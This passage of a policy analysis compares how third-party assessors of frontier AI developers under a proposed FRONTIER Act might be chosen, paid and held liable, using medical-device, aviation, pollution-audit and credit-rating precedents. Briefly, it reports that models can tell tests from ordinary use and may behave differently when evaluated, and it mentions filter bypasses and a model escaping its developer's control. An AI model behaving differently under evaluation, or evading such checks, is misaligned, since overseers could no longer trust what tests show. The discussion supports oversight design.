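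TÜV argued that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not to check the implants themselves, as Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports. It later called the fraud "undetectable" (Medical Xpress (2018)). That claim is hard to accept, because a French appeal court found that TÜV should have noticed an obvious mismatch between the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). If a factory fills 100,000 implants a year with 300 grams of gel each, for example, it needs 30 tonnes of gel. An auditor who finds invoices for only 10 tonnes can tell that something is wrong without laboratory tests.

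The PIP case is also relevant to whether one firm should do both checks on an AI developer. TÜV did both jobs at PIP, approving a design that specified the right gel and a quality system that appeared sound in its documents, but it never tested whether the implants on sale matched the design. An IVO that also did the compliance audit could make the same mistake if it tested one version of a model while customers used another.

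Courts spent more than a decade considering TÜV's liability and reached conflicting decisions. A commercial court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay compensation in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and France's top court overturned that decision in 2018. In February 2021 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence awarded €3,000 to each plaintiff in a case brought by more than 13,000 women. Three months later the Paris Court of Appeal dismissed many other women's claims, according to TÜV Rheinland's own statement, *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021). In May 2023 the top court ruled again, on appeals from several judgments that had reached what TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) calls "very different decisions".

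German courts sided with TÜV. A patient lost there twice before Germany's top civil court referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice, according to CMS's *PIP-case* (2017). The EU court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies can be liable to patients but left the conditions to national law, as Taylor Wessing's *Notified Bodies potentially liable to end users of medical devices rules CJEU* explains. It also held that the rules at the time did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, unless they had evidence of a problem. In the French criminal case, the courts treated TÜV as a victim of PIP's fraud, according to Medtech Insight's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings*.

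EU officials tightened the rules before the courts settled the claims. The European Commission recommended unannounced visits in 2013, and the 2017 regulation made them compulsory. For class III devices, the regulation also requires notified bodies to check, where appropriate, that the quantities of material match the number of finished devices. That check would probably have exposed PIP years earlier.

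An examiner of an AI developer could do something similar with computing power. Suppose the training clusters at Elm, the invented company in the top tier, performed 5 × 10^26 operations in a year, but the training runs in Elm's records add up to only 3.7 × 10^26. The missing 1.3 × 10^26 would be enough to train a frontier model that no outsider knows about. The gap alone wouldn't prove anything, since failed runs and small experiments might explain it, but the examiner should ask about it. Both kinds of examiner under the FRONTIER Act would have enough access to make this comparison, though the bill doesn't require it.

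### Stricter rules and too few assessors

The 2017 regulation also made it harder to become a notified body. More than 50 had certified devices under the older rules, but only about 20 had qualified under the new ones when they took effect in May 2021. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the shortage created bottlenecks, and the number of qualified bodies had reached 51 by December 2025.

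The extra assessors have not cleared the backlog. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) gives running totals for the association's members, which have issued about four-fifths of all certificates under the regulation.

| Running total at the end of the year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 14,539 | 20,935 | 25,978 |
| Certificates | 4,873 | 9,683 | 13,953 |
| Difference | 9,666 | 11,252 | 12,025 |

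The difference includes applications that notified bodies refused or manufacturers withdrew, as well as those still in the queue. But refusals account for little of it. Across all notified bodies, manufacturers had submitted 28,489 applications by February 2025 and received 12,177 certificates and 650 refusals, according to GMP Compliance's *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*.

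Growth in certificates has also slowed. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates issued* reports that the total, including certificates for diagnostic tests, roughly doubled in 2024 but rose by only 45% in 2025. The slowdown is smaller in absolute numbers, from about 5,600 new certificates in 2024 to about 5,200 in 2025.

Manufacturers usually wait more than a year for a certificate that covers both the quality system and a product. 60% of notified bodies take 13 to 18 months to issue one, and another 29% take 19 to 24 months, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*. The notified bodies are only partly responsible for the wait. By their own figures, the file is with the manufacturer 58% of the time, and an incomplete application is the most common reason for a refusal.

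The EU responded by extending its deadlines. Devices certified under the older rules originally had until May 2024 to get new certificates or leave the market. Legislators moved the date to the end of 2027 for the riskier devices and the end of 2028 for the rest, subject to conditions. Some devices could stay on sale under their old certificates until more than 18 years after the discovery of PIP's fraud.

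The Commission's own evaluation found that the stricter rules were making devices safer, but at a high and often disproportionate cost. RAPS also cites an EY study for the Commission, which found that more than half of EU device companies had cut their product ranges. Some of the withdrawn products may have lacked good evidence, so the figure doesn't show how much patients lost.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen the system. Notified bodies would audit less often, do more of their audits remotely, and make surprise visits only "for cause", according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025). Certificates would no longer normally expire after five years, though periodic reviews would continue, as the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum* notes. A separate proposal would lighten the checks on notified bodies themselves.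 Authorities would fully reassess them every five years, with the first reassessment after five years instead of three, according to Medtech Insight's *European Commission Proposal To Free Up Notified Body Time*.

Fewer routine audits may be reasonable if they shorten the queue, but limiting surprise visits to cases with a known cause seems like a mistake. A manufacturer that hides its fraud well, as PIP did for years, gives its assessor no cause to visit. Team-NB's *MDR Update Risk adaptive surveillance* (2026) instead proposes that the amount of surveillance depend on risk and that the law define "for-cause". Notified bodies have an interest in keeping audits because they earn fees from them, but they are right that "cause" needs a definition. A small number of random visits would still deter fraud better than any definition.

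### Boeing's employees as government inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each new aircraft design and certify that each finished aircraft matches its approved design. The agency doesn't have enough staff to do all this itself, so it delegates part of the work to manufacturers. At Boeing, a unit within the company does this work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA describes the unit as independent, but its members are Boeing employees, which makes them less independent than an IVO or a notified body.

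The best-known failure of this system is the 737 MAX. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command and relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time, from up to 0.6 degrees to up to 2.5 degrees. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about how MCAS worked, partly because Boeing had spread the information across many documents. The FAA had also delegated much of the detailed review to Boeing's unit. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds, which the crews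 of the two flights could not do.

A 2020 House Transportation Committee report cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees who acted for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

Delegation was therefore only part of the problem. An independent assessor would not have feared for a career at Boeing, but could still have been misled by Boeing's pilots or have assessed the weaker version of the software.

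Congress changed the rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can change an aircraft's path without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical design feature, it must check certain assumptions about how pilots will react. It also approves each new member of a manufacturer's unit, and supervisors who interfere with a member's work can face fines.

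The act also required an outside review of Boeing's safety culture. According to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office*, the agency appointed an expert panel in January 2023, which reported in February 2024. The panel found that Boeing had reorganised its ODA unit, which made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate against the unit's members through pay and furlough decisions.

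The FAA has since returned powers to Boeing in stages:

| Date | What the FAA did |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for finished 737 MAX aircraft |
| 2022 | Did the same for the 787 because of production problems, and renewed Boeing's overall authority for three years instead of the usual five |
| June 2025 | Renewed that authority for another three years |
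| September 2025 | Let Boeing issue certificates for the 737 MAX and 787 again, in alternate weeks with the FAA |
| 20 July 2026 | Let Boeing issue the certificates without alternating |

A letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) shows that the FAA chose the shorter renewal in 2022 so that it could demand improvements before extending Boeing's authority again. The alternating weeks that the FAA (2025) announced were a sensible way to test whether Boeing was ready, because officials could compare Boeing's results with their own on similar aircraft from the same factories. After an eight-month review, they found the results comparable, according to AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*.

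This test covers only the simpler part of Boeing's job. An airworthiness certificate for a finished aircraft mainly confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly, so issuing one is closer to a compliance audit than to an adequacy assessment. The results don't show whether Boeing's employees would now object to a dangerous new design. The FAA is delegating more in other areas. A revised order from 2025 lets authorised companies do some certification of pilots and other aviation staff, according to NBAA (2025).

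### Testing laboratories for workplace equipment

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates US workplaces, allows employers to use many kinds of electrical and other equipment only if a nationally recognised testing laboratory has certified it. The best-known of these laboratories is UL, whose mark is on many American appliances. OSHA's *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory* requires each laboratory to have suitable equipment and staff, inspect factories after certification, handle complaints fairly, and be completely independent of the manufacturers whose products it tests.

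OSHA recognises laboratories for particular test standards, so one that is competent to test power tools can't automatically certify fire alarms. J. J. Keller's *Appendix A to §1910.7* (2025) says that OSHA normally evaluates laboratories against consensus standards already in national use. Committees of manufacturers, laboratories and other experts write most of these standards. A standard can be very specific, and might require a laboratory to apply more than 1,000 volts between a tool's wiring and its metal case for one minute and check that the insulation holds.

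Specific tests make the assessor's job routine, so two competent laboratories should get the same result. A manufacturer therefore gains little by looking for a lenient laboratory, even though it pays for the test. OSHA can check a laboratory's work by repeating or observing a test, and can withdraw recognition if the laboratory does poorly. It withdrew recognition from Applied Research Laboratories in 2008 after finding deficiencies in its testing and certification, according to ISHN's *OSHA revokes ARL's status as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory* (2008). Other laboratories can do the same tests, so losing one needn't leave manufacturers without an assessor.

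The small number of reported problems is only weak evidence that the system works well, since researchers have studied it much less than company audits. Specific standards also help only with dangers that someone has already written a test for. When hoverboards began catching fire in late 2015, no US safety standard for them existed, and UL said it had not certified any. UL published requirements in early 2016, and the consumer safety regulator then told manufacturers to meet them. The standard took only months to write because batteries were already well understood. Nobody could write an equally convincing test in that time for a model's ability to escape its developer's control.

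### How the AI proposals compare

| Feature | EU medical devices | Boeing and the FAA | US testing laboratories | FRONTIER Act's IVOs (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test standard | For many features, but not for weighing benefits against risks | Mostly, in federal design rules | Yes | No, each IVO proposes its own methods |
| Who supervises the assessor | National authorities | FAA | OSHA | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
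| Unannounced access | At least once every five years | FAA inspectors can inspect the factories | Common in factory inspections | No explicit power, but access on request |
| Power to withdraw a certificate | Yes | The FAA can suspend or revoke it | Yes | The IVO issues no certificate |
| Approval of changes | Before any change that could affect a class III device's safety | Before major changes to a design | New tests for changes that affect safety | None required |
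| Capacity when rules tightened | Long queues and extended deadlines | FAA staff took over some of Boeing's work | Not usually a problem | The duty begins only after an IVO is available |

The FRONTIER Act compares well with product-safety regimes on supervision. Its July text, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, would let the Under Secretary revoke a licence, order a second assessment and read the evidence behind any report.

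IVOs' lack of power to make unannounced visits matters less for AI than for implants, because an IVO can test a model without a visit. It could open an ordinary customer account under another name and try to get past the filters, much as a notified body can buy a device on the open market. Elm could not then prepare a safer version for the test. But Elm might close the account for asking about weapons, so the Under Secretary should require developers to permit such tests. A hidden account would not reach models that Elm uses only internally, so a right to inspect systems without notice would still be valuable for those.

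The most important difference is that a new medical device can't go on sale in the EU until a notified body certifies it, so a shortage of assessors keeps products off the market. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer may release a model before any IVO has assessed it, and may keep selling it unless the Secretary of Commerce intervenes. A shortage of IVOs would leave unassessed models on sale, and the bill avoids the EU's queue mostly by accepting this risk. A queue could still form, because the time limit would start for all of the roughly five companies in the top tier once the first IVO was licensed, even if that IVO had room for only one client.

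Giving IVOs the power to withdraw a certificate would be a drastic solution. An IVO might hesitate to use it against a client that provides much of its income, and withdrawal could cut off millions of customers at once. Public officials should make that decision, and section 8 of the bill would let them tailor it more precisely than a notified body usually can. An emergency order could apply only to certain users, purposes or means of access, or only while a particular safeguard is missing. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover models made by modifying the original, so a developer couldn't escape it by fine-tuning the model and renaming it. However, officials could use this power only for an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas a notified body must act whenever samples don't match the approved design.

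### Where the analogy fails

A notified body can learn a lot from testing a few implants, because the next thousand should be nearly the same and will behave in much the same way for years. Copies of a model are even more alike, but developers update their models often and change the filters and tools around them. A safeguard can also fail when nobody has changed anything because, unlike electrical insulation, it faces thousands of people looking for new ways to break it. If a user finds a trick that gets past Elm's filter and posts it online, a favourable report from the previous week is out of date.

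Requiring an IVO's approval before every update would be slow and might delay urgent fixes. Technology Industries of Finland's *Extensive Proposal to Amend Medical Device Regulations* describes a better option in the EU's proposed reform, which would let a manufacturer and its notified body agree in advance on a plan for certain changes. The US Food and Drug Administration already accepts such plans for medical devices that contain AI. Elm and its IVO could agree that new languages need only a standard set of tests, while any extra training in biology needs a new assessment before release. This would work for changes that Elm makes, but tricks that users discover would still require constant monitoring.

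Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could often tell a test from ordinary use, though less reliably than people could. Product regulators faced a simpler version of this problem when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise laboratory tests and reduce their emissions only then. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. Unlike Volkswagen's cars, a model might learn to behave this way without anyone intending it. In both cases the remedy is to test under conditions as close as possible to ordinary use.

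The lack of an agreed test standard is a harder problem. Reviewers of medical devices also have to weigh benefits against risks, but they can count ruptures and other injuries in hundreds or thousands of implant patients. An independent verification organization (IVO) has no comparable record of AI catastrophes. OSHA can repeat a laboratory's voltage test, but an official who repeated an IVO's assessment would have to rely on many of the same uncertain assumptions.

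Some of the work could still become as routine as testing a power tool. Officials could set fixed tests for whether the model on sale is the one the IVO examined, whether the developer has logged every release, and whether unauthorised staff can copy the model weights. Section 8 may encourage this because it requires officials, before issuing a final order, to apply any methods the Secretary has published that are relevant to the emergency order. Publishing methods for the simpler questions first would leave the scarce specialists more time to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

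## Who should choose, pay and answer for the assessor?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the examined company would choose and pay its examiner for both of the Act's checks. The weakness of this client-pays model is that an examiner who reports bad news may lose the next contract.

Suppose that an IVO expects $15 million in profit from Elm over the coming years. If a harsh report makes Elm 30 percentage points more likely to switch to another IVO, the report costs the IVO $4.5 million on average. If a lenient report carries a 5% chance that officials will notice the leniency and revoke the IVO's licence, which is worth $40 million, it costs the IVO $2 million on average. The IVO is therefore financially better off writing the lenient report.

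Leniency would no longer be profitable if the chance of getting caught rose above about 11%, or if Elm couldn't choose its next IVO. Few assessors would ever do this calculation, but an IVO that tends to decide close calls in Elm's favour will probably keep its contract longer.

### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The best test of the client-pays model is a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. They report it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

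Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured air and water pollution on three visits and sent a report to the regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so presumably many auditors were skipping some of the measurements.

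The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them in textiles. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and moved 233, chosen at random, to a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of a payment from the plant.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
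- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

To set the accuracy pay, the researchers took the auditor's reading for each pollutant, subtracted the engineers' reading, and divided the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the engineers' readings varied. They combined the results into one score, which was zero if the auditor's readings matched the engineers' exactly. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

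Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors often reported readings just under the limit, perhaps because a very low figure would have looked suspicious.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
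| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance, though some auditors still understated pollution. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more pollution at plants in the new system, so better incentives changed what they reported rather than simply attracting more honest auditors. This also counts against the theory, which Duflo and colleagues cite, that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client.

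Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the fall was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants. The size of this effect is less certain than the effect on false reports, because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts it roughly in half. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

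Plants probably responded because they feared the regulator, which had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them in the year before the experiment. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the economists' report to one of their funders, describes a parallel trial in which officials roughly doubled the number of government inspections at some plants. Inspectors cited those plants more often but did not impose significantly more costly penalties, and pollution did not clearly fall. That analysis was preliminary, but it suggests that even an honest IVO would not change much if developers expected nothing to follow from its reports. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer may be free to reject its IVO's advice.

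### Which part of the reform worked?

The researchers introduced random assignment, the central fund and the rechecks together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. There is some evidence on the effect of paying auditors for accuracy, because reported pollution jumped at plants in the new system when that pay began. But it began for all of those plants at the same time, so something else that changed that year may have caused the jump.

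Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of the parts would work alone. If plants still chose their auditors, a central fund would not stop them from choosing a lenient one. Rechecks alone would leave auditors with a reason to build a reputation for leniency. Random assignment might fail if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements. Congress therefore can't expect the same result if it copies only the cheapest part of the reform.

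J-PAL, the research network that ran the study with the regulator, considers it reasonable to expect similar results in other audit markets (*Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*). The journal article warns that the findings may not apply to other sectors. That caution seems right for IVOs, because their verdicts are much harder to recheck than a pollution reading. The experiment is a much better guide to compliance audits, because they check yes-or-no facts, such as whether staff ran a promised test.

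The economists also thought their reform mattered less for Gujarat's largest polluters. Large institutions such as engineering colleges audit those plants, and the economists speculated that these auditors have more reputation to lose. Concern for reputation may not be enough to keep IVOs honest, even if they are few and well known, as they probably will be. It wasn't enough for credit-rating agencies, which were also few and well known.

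### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit-rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. From 1975, US financial regulators recognised certain agencies and relied on their ratings in rules about how much capital financial firms must hold. The borrower, or the bank that assembled the debt, chose and paid the agency. The FRONTIER Act's plan for IVOs is similar, in that the government would recognise private bodies to assess the clients who pay them.

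Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 securities backed by mortgages. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crash of 2008, found that 83% of those given that rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Having clients pay for ratings was one cause, but the agencies also used models that underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country at once. Many investors who paid for their own research made the same mistake.

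In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie separated the effect of who pays from other influences on ratings. Moody's began charging companies for rating their bonds in 1970, while its rival S&P kept charging investors until 1974. In those years, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. After S&P also started charging companies, its ratings rose to match Moody's. They rose only for bonds where S&P had more to gain from a generous rating, because it expected higher fees or the company was weaker.

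A change in the economy is unlikely to explain the result, because both agencies rated the same bonds. The result doesn't prove that the new ratings were worse, since S&P might have been too strict before. But two studies from 2011, which Duflo and colleagues summarise, also suggest that commercial interests affect ratings. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and that the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency that issuers paid with one that investors paid, and found that their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

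Official recognition may have weakened rating agencies' incentive to be careful, because the rules created demand for ratings whether or not investors trusted them. Elm would likewise have to buy an assessment even if nobody believed it.

In May 2010 the Senate voted 64–35 for an amendment under which a board would assign rating agencies to complex securities. The final Dodd-Frank Act replaced this with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up the board. When Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

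### What makes factory auditors report more

Many clothing and electronics brands send private auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for child labour, unpaid overtime and blocked fire exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when someone else did. They also reported fewer when a member of the team had audited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when all its members were men.

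The study counts only the violations that auditors reported, and the true number is unknown. Factories that pay for their own audits might simply be better run. Still, the finding on payment agrees with the evidence from Gujarat and from bond ratings, and the study also finds that it matters who visits. An IVO could act on this second finding whatever Congress decides, by changing whom it sends to a developer and giving new staff more training.

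### Who chooses and pays under the AI proposals

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, relies mainly on conflict-of-interest rules, direct reporting to the government and the threat of licence revocation. Direct reporting keeps Elm from hiding a critical report, but not from replacing the IVO that wrote it. Section 5 doesn't limit when or why a developer may replace its IVO. US-listed companies must disclose a change of auditor within four business days, along with any recent disagreements with the former auditor. The same rule for IVOs would make an unjustified dismissal more embarrassing.

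Section 5 also lacks the ban on results-based pay that applies to compliance auditors. Unless the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security adds such a ban to the conflict-of-interest rules, Elm could offer its IVO a bonus for a favourable assessment. This looks like an oversight, and one sentence would fix it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would rely much less on private assessors. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that government must do the examining at first, because no independent private market exists yet. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from August 2026, sets out how private verifiers could later take on part of the work:

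- In phase one, government examiners do all of it.
- In phase two, the developer also picks an accredited private verifier for each area of risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.
- In phase three, the developer picks one verifier for each area and the government assigns another.

An area of risk would move to private verifiers only after the regulator had certified, against fixed criteria, that there were enough accredited verifiers. The government would still do some of the examinations in every area. It would also inspect the private verifiers' work, as the audit board inspects the work of company auditors.

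| | FRONTIER Act's IVOs (July text) | ARI's private verifiers | Gujarat's new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question they answer | Is the framework good enough? | Did the developer follow its framework? | Does the plant meet the pollution limits? |
| Who chooses them | The developer | The developer, with a second one assigned by government in phase three | Researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The developer | Developers, through a fund that the regulator runs | A central fund |
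| Who rechecks the work | Officials or another IVO, if the Under Secretary asks | Government examiners, as a routine | Independent engineers, for 20% of readings |

ARI's private verifiers would check only compliance. The government would always judge adequacy itself, because ARI sees doing so as part of deciding what the next standards should require. The FRONTIER Act instead has the IVO judge adequacy. ARI's choice makes sense given the evidence on client pay, since a client who pays well has the most influence where the right answer is unclear.

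Government may not have enough capable examiners. ARI expects the main limit to be the volume of work, not a lack of competence, but that may be optimistic. Officials are also open to political pressure, as the audit board's recent troubles show, but they don't depend on a developer for their next contract.

Phase three of the blueprint would let the regulator compare verifiers chosen by developers with assigned ones. If the chosen verifiers kept finding fewer problems, the regulator could see how much more lenient verifiers were when developers picked them. Any marked difference between two examinations would prompt a review, and a verifier that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. But an assigned verifier might go easy on Elm in the hope that Elm would pick it next time. Gujarat avoided this problem because the colleges that rechecked the readings could never become those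 plants' auditors. The regulator could get a similar result by barring an assigned verifier from working for the same developer for, say, three years.

### Pooled fees, rotation and other paid work

In ARI's blueprint, developers would pay their fees into a fund, and the regulator would pay the verifiers from it. This would make it harder for a developer to pay late or bargain down the price after a bad report. It would do little to reduce leniency while developers still chose their verifiers, for the reason the Gujarat economists gave. Their experiment also didn't test an industry-paid fund, because the researchers raised the money themselves. Duflo and colleagues do recommend charging the plants if the state adopts the system permanently.

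The FRONTIER Act's top tier would have about five companies, so a fund to pay IVOs would be simple to run. If each company paid $20 million a year, the regulator would handle about $100 million a year. Setting the fee would be harder, because nobody knows yet what a good assessment costs. If the fee is too low, IVOs will skimp on the work, as Gujarat's auditors did. The regulator could ask several IVOs for estimates and revise the fee every year.

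ARI also wants to cap the share of a verifier's revenue that can come from one developer. A cap would do little for IVOs at first. If three IVOs divided five equal clients between them, one would get all its assessment income from a single client, and the other two would get half from each of their clients. A 20% cap would force all three to find a lot of other business, and the most likely customers for their skills are other AI companies. ARI seems to recognise this difficulty, since it would adjust the cap to the size of the market.

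Rotation is more promising, but its effect depends on who chooses the successor. Gujarat's old system required plants to change auditors after three years, and it failed because the next auditor also wanted the plant's business. If the Under Secretary assigned each new IVO, the departing IVO would gain little from leniency and would know that a rival would soon examine its work.

Changing IVOs would lose knowledge, because a new one might need months to understand Elm's systems. In US company audits, the lead partner must change every five years, but the firm may stay indefinitely. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory rotation of audit firms when Congress was writing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but Congress left it out. For IVOs, changing the lead assessor every two years and the firm every four would be a reasonable start, once there are enough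 firms.

Limits on other paid work are the easiest reform, since they need neither a fund nor an official to make assignments. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from selling it other services, so a strict audit risked more than the audit fee. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act then banned auditors from selling many such services to the companies they audit. The conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs could do the same. Some IVOs might struggle to pay their experts without consulting income, but they could still earn it from companies they don't assess.

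A promise of a job can influence an assessor as much as a fee can. ARI would restrict movement between developers and those who examine them, including government examiners. A long ban might deter good people from becoming assessors, because AI companies are among the few employers that want their skills. US law makes members of an audit team wait a year before taking a senior financial job at the client. A similar rule for an IVO's senior staff would probably deter few people.

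### Can anyone sue the assessor?

Suppose Elm's IVO approves a filter without testing it. Somebody then gets past the filter and uses the model in an attack that kills 200 people and destroys $2 billion of property. Section 5(q) of the July text would protect the IVO from almost every resulting lawsuit if it held a licence when it made the assessment.

The only exception covers death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Under that law, a defendant must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of an obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. The families would have to prove all of this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in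 most civil cases. They also couldn't demand the IVO's emails until a judge refused to dismiss the case, so they would need a plausible account of its intentions before they saw its records. The owners of the destroyed property would have no claim against the IVO, even if it had lied.

Company auditors are much more exposed to lawsuits. If a company sells new shares using accounts that contain a serious error, investors can sue the auditor that certified them, and the auditor must prove that it investigated reasonably to avoid liability. Investors who bought existing shares generally have to show that the auditor acted deliberately or recklessly. Clients can also sue for carelessness. In 2018 a federal judge ordered PwC to pay $625 million for failing to detect a fraud at Colonial Bank, a client that had collapsed, and PwC settled the following year for $335 million.

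| The examiner's conduct | IVO, for deaths and serious injuries | IVO, for property loss | US company auditor, for investors' losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | Immune | Immune | Liable for accounts used to sell new shares, unless it proves a reasonable investigation |
| Reckless | Immune | Immune | Usually liable |
| Deliberate | Liable if victims meet the strict test | Immune | Liable |

The immunity protects the firm that judged the safeguards adequate but not the compliance auditor, which answers an easier question and could still be sued after a disaster. It is also unclear whether the immunity covers an IVO's subcontractors, which might make a specialist laboratory reluctant to test models on pathogens.

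The case for immunity is that without it, perhaps no suitable firm would take the work. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a disaster that causes $10 billion in losses, and a 20% chance that a court would then make the IVO pay for all of it. The expected cost is $20 million a year, the IVO's entire fee. A large firm with a lot to lose would stay away, and an insurer would charge more than $20 million for a policy. A small firm with $50 million in assets might still apply, because it could not pay more than it has, so its expected cost would be only $100,000 a year. Full liability could therefore leave developers with the assessors least able to pay.

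The case against immunity is that an assessor who can't be sued has less reason to be careful. Company audits provide some evidence for this. *Litigation Risk, Audit Quality, and Audit Fees* (2008), by Ramgopal Venkataraman, Joseph Weber and Michael Willenborg, compared audits from before companies first sold shares to the public, when auditors face a stricter liability rule, with later audits of the same companies. Under the stricter rule, the accounts were more conservative and the auditors charged more. A company's first share sale is unusual in other ways, so liability may not explain the whole difference.

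ARI would accept limited protection for private verifiers while government examiners cover the same area of risk, and would reduce it as private examinations became "load-bearing". Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO's work would be load-bearing from the start, because no government examiner would routinely assess the same developer. ARI's principle would therefore rule out section 5(q) as written. But ARI's approach might drive private verifiers out of the market, because it would remove their protection just as the government came to depend on them.

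The immunity in section 5(q) would do limited harm to victims, because it doesn't protect the developer, which has far more money than the IVO. Its main effect would be to weaken the IVO's incentive to be careful, but that incentive is already small for a firm with few assets. Liability averaging $100,000 a year would hardly influence an IVO that stood to lose $4.5 million by upsetting Elm. Lawsuits after a disaster are too rare to offset the ordinary pressure to keep a client, so who chooses the IVO and how often somebody rechecks its work matter more than whether victims can sue it.

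The immunity is still broader than it needs to be. Germany caps what a listed company's auditor must pay for an ordinary mistake at €16 million, but a reform after the Wirecard scandal removed the cap for gross negligence. Congress could similarly protect IVOs from suits over honest mistakes and make them liable for gross negligence up to a cap, such as two years' fees. A loss of that size would still hurt an IVO, and insurers could probably cover it.

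Fines could deter bad work by IVOs long before a disaster. Section 5 forbids an IVO to misrepresent anything material in a report, but its civil penalties apply only to developers. An IVO that lied could lose its licence and might be prosecuted under the general law on false statements to the government, while a careless one would risk only its licence. If the Under Secretary could fine an IVO up to a year's fees for a grossly careless assessment, officials could act on what they found in a recheck before anyone was hurt, without removing one of the few firms able to do the work.

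## Are there enough competent assessors, and can they see enough?

Both of the FRONTIER Act's checks depend on qualified outsiders. As of the end of 2026, only a few organisations have examined a frontier developer from the inside, mostly for a few weeks or months and on terms the developer agreed to.

### Who could do the work

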